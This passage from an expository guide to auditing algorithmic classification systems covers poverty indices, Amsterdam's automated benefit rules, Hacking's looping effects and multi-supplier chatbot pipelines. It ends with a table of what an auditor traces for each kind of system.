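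An index fails when people use it for a new decision without justifying that use. Suppose a drought hits 200 of a district's 1,000 households, and only 60 of them are among the 200 with the lowest scores. An agency that sends relief to the lowest 200 will miss 140 of the households hit by the drought, even if its model predicts the index perfectly. If the agency reports that it reached the poorest fifth of the district, readers won't learn about those 140. Rotterdam hid a similar loss by labelling any mismatch "fraud", whether it was a mistake or a lie. An auditor should ask why people accepted the gap between the index and what it is meant to measure, whether the index is still being used for the same purpose, and whether the people who lose out can discover this and object.

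### Rules without training labels

Some systems apply conditions that people wrote, so they have no labelled examples for an auditor to inspect. Amsterdam has one for self-employed people who need temporary income support. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, software compares an applicant's answers with other records. If the answers match, and the applicant declares that the business will bring in enough again within six months, the software grants the benefit without an employee's involvement. This happens for about 5% of applications.

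For such a system, the auditor traces each condition from the law to the city's policy, the question on the form and the line of code. The conditions are proxies too. For example, a declaration about the next six months stands in for whether the business will recover, but it records what the applicant expects or is willing to sign. Because the same answers always produce the same result, the auditor does not need to measure agreement between annotators and can instead invent applicants who fall just on either side of each condition and ask specialists in benefit law what the outcome should be. The auditor also needs to trace the records used for comparison, since someone had to decide what counts as income in them too.

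### When people respond to their category

People may change in response to a label, whereas a kayak stays the same when someone labels it a canoe. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a looping effect, in which people learn how experts classify them and change how they behave or see themselves, and the experts then revise the category. His best-known example is multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often around 1970, patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade, Hacking wrote, the average number was 17, and the new symptoms became part of the diagnosis.

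Welfare systems can have similar effects. Van Schie and colleagues cite a Dutch news report that distrust of the government deters people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. If wary people stop applying, next year's training data will cover a different population. The loop in Rotterdam's training data is different because the model influenced which cases entered the records even if nobody changed their behaviour.

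An auditor of such a system needs a trace that shows when each category came into use, when the people in it learned of it, and what they stood to gain or lose. If a second round of labelling disagrees with the first, the earlier labels may have been right when staff made them. Interviews and a random check repeated every year both help to tell a real change from an error. The random check removes the effect of changes in how cases are selected, but not the effect of changes in behaviour. Some categories do not need this treatment because the things in them, such as tumours, do not respond to how they are coded, although a hospital that bills by those codes may.

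### Systems from several suppliers

The tracing procedure assumes that someone could know all the steps. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that this is often untrue of systems built on large language models. One company may supply the model, another the hosting and a third the safety filter, and each usually sees and controls only its own part. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way these parts change one another's effects.

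In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a reply to fit that classification. The employee's moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Auditing only the language model would miss the cause, while auditing the whole chatbot might catch the bad result without showing which part produced it.

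Even a complete trace from each supplier might not be enough, because a label can mean something different in a new setting. Suppose the outside service detects 90% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. Its supplier tested it on a helpline where 200 of every 1,000 messages come from people in crisis. There it flags 220 of every 1,000 messages, and 180 of those flags (82%) are right. At a company where only 10 of every 1,000 messages come from people in crisis, it flags about 59, and only 9 of those flags (15%) are right, even though the supplier's test was accurate.

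The trace therefore has to cover each point where one firm's output becomes another's input. At each point, an auditor needs to know how the supplier defines the output, how the receiving firm interprets it, which version and threshold are in use, and what kind of data the supplier tested it on. The organization that deploys the system is best placed to collect this information, but only if its contracts give it the right to ask.

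AI agents make this harder because an agent may choose a different service each time it runs, so the log has to cover each decision separately. Full disclosure is also risky, because a published safety instruction can help an attacker get around it. Neumann and Singh recommend methods for following data and decisions across such boundaries. Their paper is conceptual and includes no audit, so it does not show that competing firms would keep such a record.

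### What to trace in each kind of system

| Kind of system | What to trace | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labelled by annotators | Definition, guidelines, separate answers, rule for combining them | Compare a sample of items with the definition |
| Disease codes reused as labels | Revision of the code list, date, who assigned the code, and whether for care, statistics or billing | Have doctors diagnose a sample from notes and tests |
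| Fraud scores | What counted as a violation, how the city chose whom to investigate, which cases an earlier model picked | Compare with investigations of people chosen at random |
| Poverty estimates | What the index includes, who chose it, which decision it was meant for | See whom it misses when the decision changes |
| Written rules | The path from law to policy, form and code, and the records used for matching | Invent cases on either side of each condition |
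| Categories that people respond to | When the category changed, when people learned of it, what they stood to gain or lose | Repeat random checks over time and interview those classified |
| Parts from several suppliers | The meaning, version and threshold of each output at every hand-over | Test the parts together on data from the place of use |
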